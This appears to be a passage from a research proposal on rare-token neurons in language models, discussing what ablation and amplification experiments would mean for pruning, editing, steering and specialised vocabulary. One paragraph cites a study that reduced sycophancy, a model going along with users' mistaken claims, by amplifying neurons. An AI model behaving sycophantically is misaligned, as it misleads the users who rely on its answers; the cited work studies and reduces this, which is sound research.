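Removing the rare-token neurons would barely shrink the model, because they make up only about one per cent of one layer. Removing the last-layer neurons that have almost no effect on rare tokens could shrink it more. In Pythia-410M, these make up about 3.6 per cent of the MLP neurons in all 24 layers. They might still matter for common tokens, so developers would need to test that before removing them.

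The result would help developers decide when *pruning* can remove rare-token neurons. If ablation harms only answers with rare tokens, developers should keep these neurons in models for specialised vocabulary and test pruned models on such answers, which ordinary benchmarks may hardly include. If it harms everything equally, every pruned model should keep the neurons, but a general measure of importance should be enough to find them. If only the loss changes, removing them would be safe when the model decodes greedily, but could make its confidence less reliable. If ablation harms ordinary mathematical solutions, a model needs these neurons even if its users never ask for a rare word.

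*Model editing* usually means changing a particular fact. Whatever the experiment shows, the last layer is a poor place to do this, because a permanent change there could affect how readily the model writes a word on many subjects. If only rare-token answers were harmed, that would suggest a smaller use for these neurons. Adjusting them might help the model write a rare name after an edit in an earlier layer had introduced a new fact containing it. The other possible results would give this idea little support.

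Liu and colleagues recommend editing coordinated groups of neurons instead of single ones. The experiment could test this by comparing the damage from ablating a whole group with the total damage from ablating each of its neurons separately. If the two are about equal, there is little reason to treat the neurons as a group.

*Steering* means changing activations while the model runs, so the change can be temporary. If the neurons mainly affect rare tokens, an operator might strengthen them for a medical report and leave them alone in ordinary conversation. If they affect every task equally, the same adjustment would have side effects in all of them. If they change only the loss, steering could make sampled text more or less varied but would rarely change the answer under greedy decoding. If they matter at uncertain steps in mathematics, steering them to improve vocabulary could disrupt the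 model's reasoning.

Liu and colleagues give specialised text as a reason to study rare tokens. The medical test would support this only if ablation made the model write fewer correct terms, and if those terms contained tokens that are rare in the general training text. A higher loss on medical text wouldn't be enough, because the model might still produce the same words. If ablation harmed medical and everyday answers equally, that would show that the neurons are useful in medicine, but developers would have no reason to treat them as a tool for specialised vocabulary. Developers would also have no reason to do so if ablation harmed only mathematical solutions.

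### What amplification would add

A simple way to test amplification alongside ablation is to replace each activation with

$$n'=\bar{n}+g\,(n-\bar{n})$$

where $g=0$ is mean ablation, $g=1$ leaves the model unchanged, and $g=2$ doubles the neuron's variation around its average. The researchers should adjust boosting and suppressing neurons separately, because strengthening both could cancel out. Weakening the suppressing neurons might help as much as strengthening the boosting ones.

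There is some evidence that amplifying a few neurons can improve a model's behaviour. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activations of ten neurons linked to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken claims, in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The share of good responses rose from 56 to 88 per cent on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, from 44 to 72 per cent on 50 new prompts, and from 49 to 63 per cent on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The gain shrank as the tests became less like the original prompts.

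Trying many settings also makes it likely that some will appear to help by chance. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, strengthened neurons that responded to particular tasks in two GPT-2 models, and ran 24,192 experiments across 12 tasks, or about 2,000 per task. If no setting had any effect and each was given a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, about 50 per task would look like improvements. Whoever runs the experiment should choose $g$ on one set of questions and report the result on another.

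Amplification could also improve performance on rare words while hurting performance on common ones. *LongTail-Swap* found this pattern without changing any neurons. Adding a training sentence that contained the rare word to the prompt improved almost all models on the rarest words, but the same method significantly lowered accuracy on more frequent ones. An amplification test should therefore report results for each frequency group, because an average could hide either effect.

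Improving accuracy on new questions by strengthening rare-token neurons would be stronger evidence of their practical value than damage from ablation. It would show that the model had nearly produced the right answer and needed only a small change in the last layer to produce it. Researchers can estimate the possible gain in advance by counting the wrong answers where the right token was a close second. If there are few, strengthening the neurons can't correct many errors, even if removing them does a lot of harm.
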